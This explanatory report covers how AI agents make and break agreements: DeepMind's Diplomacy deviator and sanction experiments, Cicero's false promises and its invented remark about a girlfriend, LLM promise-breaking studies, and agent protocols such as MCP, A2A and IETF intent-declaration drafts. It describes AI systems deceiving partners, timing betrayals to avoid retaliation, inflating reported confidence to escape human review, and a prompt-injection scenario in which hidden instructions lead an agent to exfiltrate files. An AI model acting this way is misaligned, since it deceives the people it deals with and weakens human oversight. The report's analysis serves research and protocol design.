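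Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, two programs can agree only on peace. Peace means that for one turn, neither may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help another unit to do so. Each program decides separately whether to offer peace to each of the others, and the contract takes effect if two programs offer it to each other. A program can be at peace with several others at once.

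Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes the exact order for every unit on both sides. Each program can propose one contract to each of the six others. It then chooses one of the contracts it has sent or received, and a deal exists only if the other party chooses the same one. A program can therefore have only one deal per turn, and a program that receives a one-sided offer will probably choose a better one from somebody else.

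To decide whether to offer peace, a program simulates the next turn many times with and without the contract and compares its average chance of winning. For full contracts, it samples promising combinations of orders and looks for the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains, a rule called the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose one contract would raise A's chance of winning by 4 percentage points and B's by 1, and another would raise both by 2.5. The total gain is the same, but the products are 4 and 6.25, so A proposes the even split, which B is more likely to accept. The program measures gains against what each side could get without this deal, including from a deal with someone else.

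Kramár and colleagues first made all contracts binding and played 10,000 games with each mix of negotiating and silent programs. Negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent programs with peace contracts, and up to 2.49 times as often with full contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game. The second ratio reflects the silent program's losses more than each negotiator's gains. If every game has one winner, six negotiators facing one silent program would each win about 15.6% of games and the silent program would win 6.3%, compared with 14.3% each if all seven were equal.

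### Programs that accept a deal and ignore it

The researchers then let some programs break their contracts. A Simple Deviator accepts contracts but chooses its orders as if it had made none. This gave it a significant advantage, because its partners had restricted their own moves and it had not. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, simulates the next turn on that basis and picks its best move, even if the contract forbids it. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

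Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Each starts when a program sees a partner make a move that their contract ruled out, and lasts for the rest of the game.

Binary Negotiators stop sending proposals to the deviator and reject all the proposals it sends. Sanctioning Agents try to make the deviator lose. An ordinary program picks the move that gives it the best chance of winning, while a Sanctioning Agent picks the move that puts its own chance furthest above the deviator's. Suppose one move would leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 20% chance and the deviator with 15%, and another would leave them with 18% and 8%. The Sanctioning Agent picks the second, which lowers its own chance by two percentage points but the deviator's by seven.

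Refusing to deal greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but the deviators could still win more often when few players used this defence. Sanctions worked better. When sanctioners outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioners under both protocols.

A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for even a slight gain, so it usually does so early, when its victims have most of the game left to retaliate. A player that only loses its trading partners can still fight on equal terms, but one under sanctions faces opponents who will accept losses to hurt it. Every order is public, so detection in the stag hunt's penalty condition is certain here, and the penalty is the amount by which the other players can reduce the deviator's chance of winning.

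### A program that learns when to break its word

The penalty shrinks as the game nears its end or the victims grow weak. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a set threshold and, at the same time, the other players' remaining strength is below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried different thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents and kept the thresholds that worked best.

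| Result for the Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Full contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

In games with one winner, an edge of 1.7% would mean winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. Even that small gain is uncertain. The researchers ran just over 40,000 games per setting, and if each game counts as a win or a loss, the standard error of the ratio is about 1.4%. They also reported the best of several settings, which favours lucky results. The timing of the program's betrayals is more informative, because it learned to wait until its victims could do little to retaliate. Human players sometimes also keep their promises for most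 of the game before one decisive betrayal.

Another weakness of sanctions is that they also hurt the sanctioner. In the example above, the sanctioner gave up two points to punish a breach that had already happened. A program that learned from experience might stop punishing breaches, and others could then break their contracts safely. It might also start breaking contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioners was therefore close to stable but not fully stable. As possible remedies, they suggest having the same players meet over many games, or using reputation systems or something like a court.

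### Cicero's messages and its plans

Meta's Cicero could negotiate with people in ordinary language, which programs that exchange formal contracts can't do. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Meta's Diplomacy team, Cicero played 40 games in an online league, scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

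Cicero combined a language model with a separate planner, which worked as follows.

1. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation so far. It then chose orders for Cicero, along with orders that the recipient of the next message might plausibly give.
2. The language model wrote a message that fitted both sets of orders.
3. Filters removed messages that made no sense or contradicted the plan. They also removed some that would have damaged Cicero's position, such as a warning to a player it was about to attack.
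4. As the conversation continued, the planner calculated again, and the new orders could differ from the old ones.

Each message was therefore meant to match Cicero's plan when it was sent. But Cicero submitted its orders only after the last exchange, and it did not have to follow a plan it had described earlier. It could truthfully tell Austria that it would leave a border alone, then receive a better offer from Russia and attack Austria in the same turn. The filters also let it mislead by omission, since it could discuss one part of the board without mentioning an attack elsewhere.

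Cicero's developers called it "largely honest and helpful", and one of them wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Park and colleagues rejected both descriptions in *AI Deception* (2023) after examining transcripts of its games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England believed this, it told Germany that the move could go ahead. Cicero had planned the attack before it made the promise, so a later change of mind can't explain why the promise was false.

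Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, defends the system in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). He says that its messages were aligned with its plans, that it generally did not lie, and that there was a good strategic reason for this. Zijlstra knows the system well but is not a neutral witness.

Both accounts can be true of different messages. A few transcripts can show that Cicero sent false promises, but not how often. Cicero's plans consisted of orders to units, so a filter that compares messages with orders may not catch a conditional promise, such as one to defend England "if anyone invades", which need not correspond to any order. Tying messages to planned moves also did not prevent false statements about other things. In another of Park's examples, a person asked Cicero where it had been after a break in play, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

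With the planner's logs, someone could count how many of Cicero's broken promises were already false when it made them and how many became false later, but England would have lost the North Sea in either case.

It is also unclear how much Cicero's messages helped it win. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) assessed its play, and later researchers cite the paper as evidence that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy.

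### Language models that play the full game

Cicero needed special training on human games, but since 2025 general-purpose language models have played the full game from instructions in a prompt. The online publication Every ran an early tournament and reported in *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) that the most successful models learned to lie and betray. Lacort and Alfaro's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play* describes how OpenAI's o3 formed false alliances, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray others even when it was losing. Both accounts are anecdotal and cover a small number of games.

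*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) measured broken promises more systematically. Four models each played France in eight games, with up to three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and picked out promises. If it found several, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared that promise with France's next orders. The table gives the share of promises broken. The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral Small are calculated from the paper's breakdown by type.

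| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

The models also made different kinds of promises. Almost half of Kimi K2's were to join an attack, compared with a quarter of Gemini's and a twentieth of Mistral's. But this explains little of the difference in reliability. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. The largest gap between the two was in promises not to attack.

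Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom, but incompetence could explain much of this pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a specific, valid order at the right time. The game rejected 6–14% of orders across the benchmarked models, and the researchers note that support orders were rare and often invalid. Because the count of broken promises includes failures to act, a model that tried to help but wrote a faulty order could be counted as breaking its promise.

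The judging is also uncertain. On a sample of 50 messages, three runs of the judge agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All three runs used GPT-4o, so they could make the same mistakes. The models kept private strategic diaries during the games, and comparing each promise with the diary entry from the same turn could help separate lies from blunders.

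Even so, promises may have restrained some models. The strongest, o3, stayed on good terms with other players as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues think this made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. Its average score was 3.1 points higher than Kimi K2's when the researchers banned messages, and 0.65 points higher when both could negotiate. Only the 3.1-point gap was statistically significant, but with 20 games per model, the difference between the two gaps could be chance.

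Later experiments outside Diplomacy also found many false announcements. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game about sharing natural resources in which agents could attack each other and declared their intentions for the next turn. Their actions did not match 44% of declarations when the rules gave them no permission to lie, and 65% when the rules allowed it. Most of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34%. Some of the other mismatches may have been harmless, since the count includes threatened attacks that agents didn't carry out. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that in a simulated nuclear crisis, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash all signalled intentions that they did not mean to follow.

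None of these rates describes language models in general. Duffy and colleagues tested models from 2025 in one position on the board, mostly against small opponents, and Shi and colleagues found in simpler games that opportunities to gain from breaking a promise depend heavily on the rules. There is even less evidence on punishment. In the resource game, giving agents a memory of their neighbours' behaviour barely changed the overall rate of false declarations. DeepMind's sanctioners had a fixed rule for using what they saw, but a language model with the same information may not act on it.

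### Punishing breaches outside the game

Sanctions worked in DeepMind's experiments partly because players could see every move and had to keep playing against those they had betrayed. The drone companies around Dallas are in a similar situation, since the same few operators share the airspace every day. But they can see the positions of each other's drones only when something has gone wrong, so a small departure from a plan may go unnoticed. Cars are less like the players in the experiments, because a driver who breaks an agreement on the motorway will probably never meet the same car again, and the cars' pseudonyms soon change.

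In DeepMind's games, each defender reacted only when a deviator broke a contract with that defender. That rule would be far too weak on a road, where the victim rarely gets another chance to respond. Someone would have to collect and share reports of breaches, as the Misbehaviour Authority is supposed to do for false V2V messages.

Breaches were also easy to identify, because each contract listed the permitted orders and any other order broke it. Breaches of the flight plans that drone operators file are almost as easy to identify. It is harder to settle whether someone has broken a promise made in ordinary language, like Cicero's offer to defend England.

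DeepMind's programs could always carry out the orders they had agreed to, so they broke agreements only by choice. Cars and drones will sometimes be unable to do what they agreed to. An honest agent that fails to keep 1% of its agreements has only a 37% chance of keeping 100 in a row, so a rule that permanently punished an agent for its first breach would eventually punish almost every agent. Real sanctions would have to expire, or apply only to agents that break their agreements unusually often.

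Punishing an unreliable operator can also hurt whoever does the punishing. A delivery company that refused to cooperate with an unreliable competitor might delay its own flights, so it would be tempted to forgive too easily. A regulator could impose the penalty instead, which would spare competitors that burden. It could also discourage late betrayals by requiring each operator to leave a deposit, refundable only after its last agreement had ended.

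## Agent communication protocols, from FIPA to the drafts of 2026

DeepMind's Diplomacy programs had a fixed format for their contracts. Software agents built by different companies also need a shared language to make agreements, and its designers have to decide what a message like "I agree" means. Since the 1990s, they have treated such a message either as a statement of what the sender intends or as an obligation the sender takes on.

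### Messages defined by beliefs and intentions

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, chose intentions. Its language has 22 types of message, including "inform", "propose" and "agree", and FIPA defined each of them in a logic of beliefs and intentions. Agent i may inform agent j of a statement p only if

B_i p ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j p ∨ Uif_j p).

B_i p means i believes p. The rest means i does not think j already has an opinion about p, whether firm (Bif) or uncertain (Uif). The intended effect is that j comes to believe p, but j is free not to.

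FIPA built "agree" and "propose" out of "inform". Let Done(a) mean that i has carried out action a, and let I_i mean that i intends something. Leaving out an optional condition that the sender can attach, the definitions are

agree(i, j, a) = inform(i, j, I_i Done(a))

propose(i, j, a) = inform(i, j, I_j Done(a) ⇒ I_i Done(a)).

In FIPA's language, an agent that agrees to an action tells the other agent that it intends to do it. An agent that proposes an action says that it will intend to do it once the other agent wants it done. "Agree" therefore declares a plan without committing the agent to it. A robot that agrees to wait at a doorway, means it, and changes its mind a second later has still used "agree" correctly.

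If A never meant to wait, it has misused the word, but nobody else can tell. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998), Michael Wooldridge asked how anyone could check that a program obeys a definition based on beliefs and intentions, even with access to its code. The code contains variables and instructions, and FIPA has no rule for deciding which of them amount to a belief or an intention. Even with such a rule, the check might need too much computation, depending on the logic. One remedy he explored was to define what an agent knows in terms of the states its program can be in.

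In *Agent Communication Languages* (1998), Munindar Singh argued that a standard needs a compliance test based on public behaviour, because companies normally can't see the code of each other's agents. He also objected that definitions like FIPA's assume sincere agents, when agents that trade for competing owners may have good reasons to be insincere.

FIPA's approach can still work inside one company. Some agents store their goals as an explicit list, so a programmer can make the agent send "agree" only when the action is on the list, and an inspector can check the logs. AI agents, which are software systems that take actions through tools over several steps, are now usually built on language models and have no such list. They can write down a plan, but it may not reflect what produces their actions.

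### Commitments that an outsider can check

Singh's alternative was to define messages by the obligations they create. In later work, he and his co-authors write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome).

The debtor owes the creditor the outcome if the condition is met. For example, a shop's agent might offer to deliver groceries by 18:00 if the customer pays €40 by noon. This offer creates the commitment C(shop, customer, €40 paid by noon, groceries delivered by 18:00).

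| Event | State of the commitment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00: the shop makes the offer | Created | The shop's message |
| 11:30: the customer pays | Detached, so the shop now owes the delivery unconditionally | The payment record |
| 17:40: the groceries arrive | Discharged | A signature at the door |
| Or 18:00 passes with no delivery | Violated | No record of a delivery |

If the customer hadn't paid by noon, the commitment would have expired and the shop would owe nothing. The customer can also release the shop from its promise. The shop can cancel, but the rules both sides have accepted determine whether it may do so without a penalty. An agent that has declared a plan, by contrast, can normally just announce a new one.

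None of these states depends on what the shop's agent believed or wanted. If the van breaks down, the commitment is violated even though the shop was honest, and a separate rule determines whether the breakdown excuses the violation. Two parties can therefore agree that a delivery was late without first settling why.

Commitments are only as easy to check as the events they mention. A courier may record a delivery that the customer never received, and "fresh vegetables" is open to dispute. A breach also becomes apparent only when the deadline passes. That is soon enough for groceries, since the shop can refund the money, but not for a car that has promised to leave a gap. And a promise about an outcome leaves the method open. A grocery customer normally needs to know only when the delivery will come, not which route the van will take, but someone supervising an AI agent that has promised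 to free up disk space will want to know which files it is going to delete.

### What A2A and MCP carry

The two main protocols for AI agents use neither FIPA's logic nor Singh's commitments. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent give a task to another. For example, before a travel agency's software asks a hotel's software to find a room, it reads the hotel's agent card, a public description of the hotel's agent. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's fields, which include the agent's name, description, provider, capabilities, and ways to connect and log in. The card describes what the agent can do in general, but not what it will do next.

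The travel software then sends the task and follows its progress. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an open-source industry body, a task in version 1.0 is always in one of nine states. These include submitted, working, completed and failed, as well as newer states for tasks that the agent has rejected or that need a login. This is mostly status sharing. "Working" means that the hotel's agent has started, but it doesn't show whether the agent is about to hold a room, charge a card or ask a third agent for help.

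By design, A2A does not require agents to share their plans. Under its specification's principle of "opaque execution", agents can cooperate without sharing "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations", so a company can offer an agent without exposing how it works. A2A also has no counterpart to a violated commitment. The agent doing the work reports whether it completed or failed the task, so a client that doubts the report has to look for evidence elsewhere.

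The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools such as a calendar, a database or a file system. The program that provides a tool is called a server, and the agent's side is the client. A server can attach four annotations to each tool.

| Annotation | What it describes | Assumed if missing | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation |
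| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite things | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | It deals with outside parties | Yes | Treat its output with suspicion |

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), every annotation is officially a hint. In a March post on the protocol's blog, its maintainers (2026) explain that clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The maintainers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give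 annotations.

The cautious defaults make these doubts more serious. A client that follows them already treats an unlabelled tool as unsafe, so hints can change its behaviour only by making it less careful, and those are the hints a dishonest server would send. But clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, so an honest server's "destructive" label can still prompt a useful warning.

Annotations also describe one tool at a time, but the danger often comes from combining tools. The maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three may read a calendar entry containing an attacker's hidden instructions, then collect private files and send them to the attacker. Each step could look harmless on its own. A plan that covered all the steps would give a client more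 information than a label on each tool, at least until the hidden instructions changed the plan.

Neither protocol requires an agent to declare its next action. The closest equivalent in MCP is the tool call, which names the tool and its inputs. The agent's host software can show the call to the user before sending it, and the March 2025 specification (copy published by Glama, 2025) required hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But a tool call is an order the server carries out on receipt, and it covers only one step.

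The latest version of MCP, released on 28 July 2026, still does not require agents to declare their actions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It does make it easier for a tool to pause and ask the user to confirm. The database company Supabase plans to use this to show the cost of a new project before creating it, or to warn about a query that would delete data. Because the warning comes from the tool, it can describe what the query will do but not the agent's reason for running it.

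The new version also makes it slightly harder to attach a plan to a series of calls. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of sessions, so the protocol no longer groups related calls. To link several calls, a server has to issue its own reference number and have the agent repeat it each time. Another proposal, still listed as a draft in the protocol's documentation in the spring of 2026, would let a client find out what a particular call would do before making it.

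### Drafts are not standards

Several engineers have proposed adding declarations as a separate layer. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft. It is not an adopted standard, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it. The Intent Declaration Primitive is labelled "Standards Track", but authors choose that label themselves, and it means only that they want the draft to become a standard.

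At a meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026, the IETF discussed whether to set up a group for agent protocols. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a non-binding show of hands in which 154 people favoured forming a group and 51 opposed it. But only 38 thought the proposed scope was right, while 124 thought it was wrong. Altanai Bisht objected that the scope excluded the security of agents' behaviour. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until others had shown that agents could pass authorisation information along safely. Only 42 people said they were willing to implement the protocols, and 28 said they were not.

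### The Intent Declaration Primitive

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for declaring actions. Sato argues that existing standards can establish whether an agent has permission to act, but leave no record of its reasons for acting. The draft requires an agent to declare each action to an enforcing component, software that stands between the agent and whatever it is trying to change. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how far that component could test each field.

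| Field | Content | Can the component test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | The session, the object affected, the agent's authorisation and the step number | Yes |
| Requested action | The name of one action, such as "confirm booking" | Yes |
| Goal | Up to 500 characters of text | No |
| Basis | A category (such as a rule, an inference, an instruction or a retry) and up to 1,000 characters of explanation | Partly, since the log shows whether a "retry" follows an earlier refusal |
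| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 | Not at the time |
| Need for a human | None, recommended or required | No |

Suppose an agent at a travel company wants to cancel a customer's booking.

1. The agent sends its declaration in the same call as its request to cancel.
2. The component checks the format and the identifiers. It rejects any request that has no declaration.
3. The component signs the declaration and adds it to a log that the agent cannot edit.
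4. The component checks the request against the operator's policy. The policy can take account of the declared confidence, the category of reasoning and the need for a human.
5. If the policy allows the cancellation, it goes ahead and the component logs the result. If not, the agent receives the reason, and ideally a list of actions it could take instead. If the agent declared that it needed human judgement, the request waits for a person even when the policy allows it.
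6. The component compares the action in the declaration with the action that took place.

The declaration goes into the log before the policy check, so the agent cannot invent a reason after seeing the outcome. The log establishes when the agent gave its reason, but the reason may still be false.

An untrue reason can still help an investigator. Suppose the agent declares that it is cancelling because the customer asked it to, when it was actually following text that an attacker had hidden in a web page. The agent may have sincerely mistaken the text for a request from the customer. The investigator can check the customer's messages, find no such request, and start looking for its source. A log showing only the cancellation would give the investigator less reason to look.

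### How the draft treats a false declaration

Sato concedes that a declaration is not proof, and that a compromised agent may misstate its reasoning. The main safeguard is the comparison in step 6, which checks whether two action names match character by character. This would catch an agent that declares "confirm booking" and then cancels one, but not an agent that confirms a booking to earn a commission from the hotel while claiming to do it for the customer's benefit.

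The draft also schedules the comparison for after the action. The agent supplies both action names in a single call, one in its declaration and one in its request, and the draft requires them to be the same, so the component could reject a mismatch before the action. The response to a mismatch also appears to have become milder. Sato's version of 10 June 2026 had the component automatically refer every mismatch to a person, while the version of 30 June specifies a warning in the audit records.

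Confidence is the easiest field to abuse. An operator might let an agent issue refunds on its own only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.75. Any agent that wants to issue the refund then has a reason to report 0.75, whatever its real confidence, so the number is no longer self-signalling in the sense used for the stag hunt. The draft makes this worse by requiring each refusal to list the declared values that would have led to approval. In Sato's example, the guidance to a refused agent mentions a required confidence of "0.75 or above", although the draft elsewhere forbids guidance that reveals such thresholds. An agent that had reported 0.6 would learn to report at least 0.75 next time.

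Sato's defence is for the component to check at least ten declarations and issue a warning if the agent often reports a confidence of 0.8 or more and then meets a refusal or a referral to a human. The draft defines this test in two incompatible ways. Suppose an agent makes ten confident declarations and the component refuses one. The written rule divides confident declarations by refusals, which gives 10, far above the limit of 0.4, so a nearly faultless agent gets a warning. The formula for the log entry divides refusals by confident declarations, which gives 0.1 and no warning. Sato clearly meant the formula, since the draft explains the limit as 40% of confident declarations ending in refusal or referral.

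Even the corrected test is the wrong one for catching a dishonest agent, because it compares the agent's reported confidence with the policy's decisions rather than with how the actions turned out. An agent that reports high confidence and only requests actions the policy allows would look perfectly calibrated, however bad its judgement.

The draft also has a declaration for the whole session, in which the agent names the final state it expects to reach and possibly a fallback. The component checks that this outcome falls within the agent's authority and signs it before work begins. The declaration is closer to Singh's outcome than to a plan because it doesn't list the steps. The draft requires it only for the highest class of agents.

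### Ignoring the agent's reasons

A rival proposal, *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026), describes a signed request called an intent envelope, which contains the action, its target and its exact details. The software that carries out the action must decide based only on verified authority and ignore any reason the agent gives. Otherwise, an agent with little authority could persuade a more powerful system to act for it.

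In Vandoulas's example, an agent asks to pay a merchant €50 for an invoice. The envelope specifies the account, the amount and the currency, and marks the payment as high-risk and in need of approval. The payment system will carry out exactly what the agent declares, so there is no second description of the action that could differ from the first. Sato's comparison of action names would treat payments of €50 and €5,000 as the same action. Under AIDP they are different requests, and a person's approval of one does not cover the other.

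Vandoulas also sets out how a person approves a request. The request waits in a "pending approval" state, and the agent receives a notice so that it doesn't treat the request as lost. Neither the agent that made the request nor any agent in the chain that delegated it may approve it. If nobody answers in time, the protocol cancels the request. These time limits can clash. In the invoice example, the approver has an hour to decide, but the payment expires after five minutes, and an expired request has to be cancelled even while a person is considering it.

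Vandoulas recommends showing approvers a digest, a short code computed from the exact request, rather than relying on a free-text summary. This prevents an agent from describing one payment and submitting another. But a person can't read a digest, so the approver's software still has to put the exact request into understandable words.

When explanations are ignored, an agent authorized to pay invoices could pay a fraudulent one, and the envelope would show nothing wrong. Under Sato's draft, the agent would at least have to write down why it was paying, and an honest but unsure agent could ask for human review. An operator could combine the two approaches by letting an agent's statements tighten the rules but never relax them. For example, if an agent reported low confidence, its request would go to a human. An agent could still exaggerate its confidence to avoid that review, but it would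 gain nothing else, and the operator could require a review for every risky action regardless.

### Keeping the user's instruction intact

The declarations in these two drafts come from the agent. In *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, four Huawei engineers (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focus more on what happens to the instruction that the agent received. They use "intent" for the requester's goal rather than the agent's plan. Their draft lists seven threats and nine requirements but does not define a protocol or a message format.

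One threat is a forged origin: a malicious app on a phone could make up a request that seems to come from the phone's owner, and a remote service would act on it. Jiang and colleagues recommend checking the origin on the phone, because that is the only place to detect which app made the request and whether the owner was using it at the time. The service then has to verify the result of that check before it acts.

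Another threat is drift, where an instruction changes as it passes through several agents. Suppose a user asks for a hotel under €150 a night with free cancellation. The first agent summarises the request and drops the cancellation requirement. The second looks for hotels, and the third books a non-refundable room for €140. Each agent may have declared its next action truthfully and done what it declared, but the booking still doesn't match what the user asked for.

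Jiang and colleagues therefore want the original limits to stay with the request until the final step, where the booking service would check them again. Agents along the way could narrow the limits but not widen them. Jiang and colleagues also distinguish a limit that an agent broke from a check that never took place. The record shows a broken limit directly, but an investigator can notice a missing check only if they know there should have been one. Sato's draft would make a missing declaration noticeable, since the log would show an action with no declaration before it.

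### AP2 and the signed instruction

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025 with support from dozens of payment and technology companies, applies a similar idea to shopping. Its central documents are mandates, digitally signed records of what somebody authorised. Under AP2, the user signs the instruction to the agent, rather than the agent signing its own plan.

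In the original version, the procedure depends on whether the user is present at purchase. If so, the agent finds the goods and the merchant signs a cart with the exact items and price. The user then checks the cart and signs it too, which creates a cart mandate. The merchant's signature is much like the shop's promise in the delivery example, because the merchant promises to supply these goods at this price if the user pays before the offer expires.

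If the user will be absent, they sign an intent mandate in advance. It might authorise the agent to buy white running shoes in size 42 for up to €120 before Friday. The agent can then buy a suitable pair when one appears, without asking again. The bank or card network judges the risk using a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

Signing the instruction makes sense for payments because disputes are usually about what the customer authorised. The customer can point to the €120 limit if the agent pays €160, and the merchant can point to the signature if the customer denies ordering any shoes. The agent's plan would be less useful as evidence because it has to change whenever a shop runs out of stock or changes a price.

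The mandate does not show whether the agent chose well. If the agent buys the shoes for €118 when another shop has them for €90, it has stayed within the limit. It may have searched badly, or its developer may earn a commission from the more expensive shop, and AP2 has no declaration that would help the customer tell which. The agent can also influence the instruction itself, because it writes the description in the intent mandate, which the user then confirms. A user who skims the description may sign something broader than they asked for.

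### Gains and costs

The best-established benefit of agent protocols is interoperability. Connecting every pair among 20 incompatible agent systems would take 190 translators, whereas a shared protocol needs only one adapter per system. MCP's software kits are now downloaded almost half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. But MCP and A2A became popular without requiring agents to declare their plans, so their success is not evidence for declarations. It may even be evidence against declarations, since developers could adopt both protocols without revealing how their agents work.

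Declarations could plausibly help audits, but nobody has measured the benefit. None of the three IETF drafts reports an experiment in which declarations helped detect or prevent a bad action. Sato describes repeated requests after a refusal as a "measurable" waste of computing power, but gives no measurement. Sato's draft also presents its log as a way to meet Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. That article does not require a system to record its reasons, so an ordinary log of actions might be enough.

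Audits also need someone to hold responsible. At the Vienna meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, so a record may outlast any way to find out who owned the agent. A signed declaration is of little use to the customer if the signature can be traced only to a temporary account that no longer exists.

The drafts contain no figures for delay either, but it can be roughly estimated. Sato's two main text fields together hold up to 1,500 characters. A language model writes in fragments of about four characters, so filling both fields takes about 375 fragments. At 100 fragments a second, that adds almost four seconds to each action, or more than 12 minutes to a task with 200 actions. Declarations of 200 characters would add about half a second each. The operator could also require declarations only for actions that are hard to undo, so the agent would not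 have to explain every search it runs or file it opens.

Waiting for people takes much longer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do limited damage. Businesses want more annotations than MCP has now. No MCP client shows annotations in its approval prompts, so users don't yet benefit from much of the information that servers provide. About 17% of its users have switched on GitHub's read-only mode, the closest equivalent in wide use.

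Disclosure matters most when the receiver is the other party to a deal. If a buyer's agent declares that its goal is to get a hotel room for at most €150, the hotel's agent has no reason to offer €120. Sato avoids this by sending declarations to the operator's own component, not to other agents. But the log then becomes a detailed record of what customers and companies are trying to do. The draft prohibits personal information in the text fields, which protects privacy but removes some of the most useful explanations. An agent that cancels a trip because the customer is in hospital would have to leave out the reason.

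When language models made false announcements in the game experiments, the other players could see afterwards what the models had done. But there may never be an event that shows whether a declared goal or level of confidence was true. An operator who wants reliable declarations should therefore ask mainly for claims that somebody can check later, such as the exact files an agent will delete, the highest price it will pay or the time by which it will finish.

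## Software agents that show a person their plan before acting

Many AI agents show their users a plan before starting work, although neither A2A nor MCP requires an agent to declare its next action. The plan is usually a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit, reject or approve. The agent may ask again before a risky step such as a payment or a deletion.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that works this way. If an employee asked it to book a shuttle to work, it would show the employee its plan before booking.

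1. If the request is unclear, the software asks a question, such as where the shuttle should pick the employee up.
2. It drafts a plan as a list of sentences.
3. The employee corrects the plan, for instance by adding the right booking link, and presses "Accept Plan". The software does not start the task before that.
4. The software carries out the steps and shows its progress. The employee can pause it at any time or take over the browser, perhaps to choose another seat.
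5. It asks for approval before it makes the booking.
6. Afterwards, the employee can look up what the software did at each step.

Mozannar and colleagues expected joint planning to save time, because a misunderstanding is much easier to fix before an agent has worked for an hour than afterwards. Users may also know things that the agent doesn't. In the researchers' example, an agent plans to buy a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft officially sells it. The researchers wrote plans as sentences because computer programs, though more flexible, would be harder for people to read. But sentences leave many details open, which the agent usually settles later by itself.

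Coding agents may ask for approval far more often, since many of their commands could damage files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval.

### Tidying up a database

Suppose an employee of an online shop tells an agent to "tidy up the customer database". The agent looks at the tables and proposes four steps:

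1. Back up the customer table.
2. Merge customers who have the same email address.
3. Delete customers who have not ordered anything for three years.
4. Delete the table "customers_old".

The employee can see at once that step 3 goes beyond tidying. Other problems will appear only when the agent starts work.

| Possible harm | Can a reader of the plan catch it? | What would reveal it later |
|---|---|---|
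| The agent deletes inactive customers whom the shop wanted to keep | Yes | A list of the customers due for deletion |
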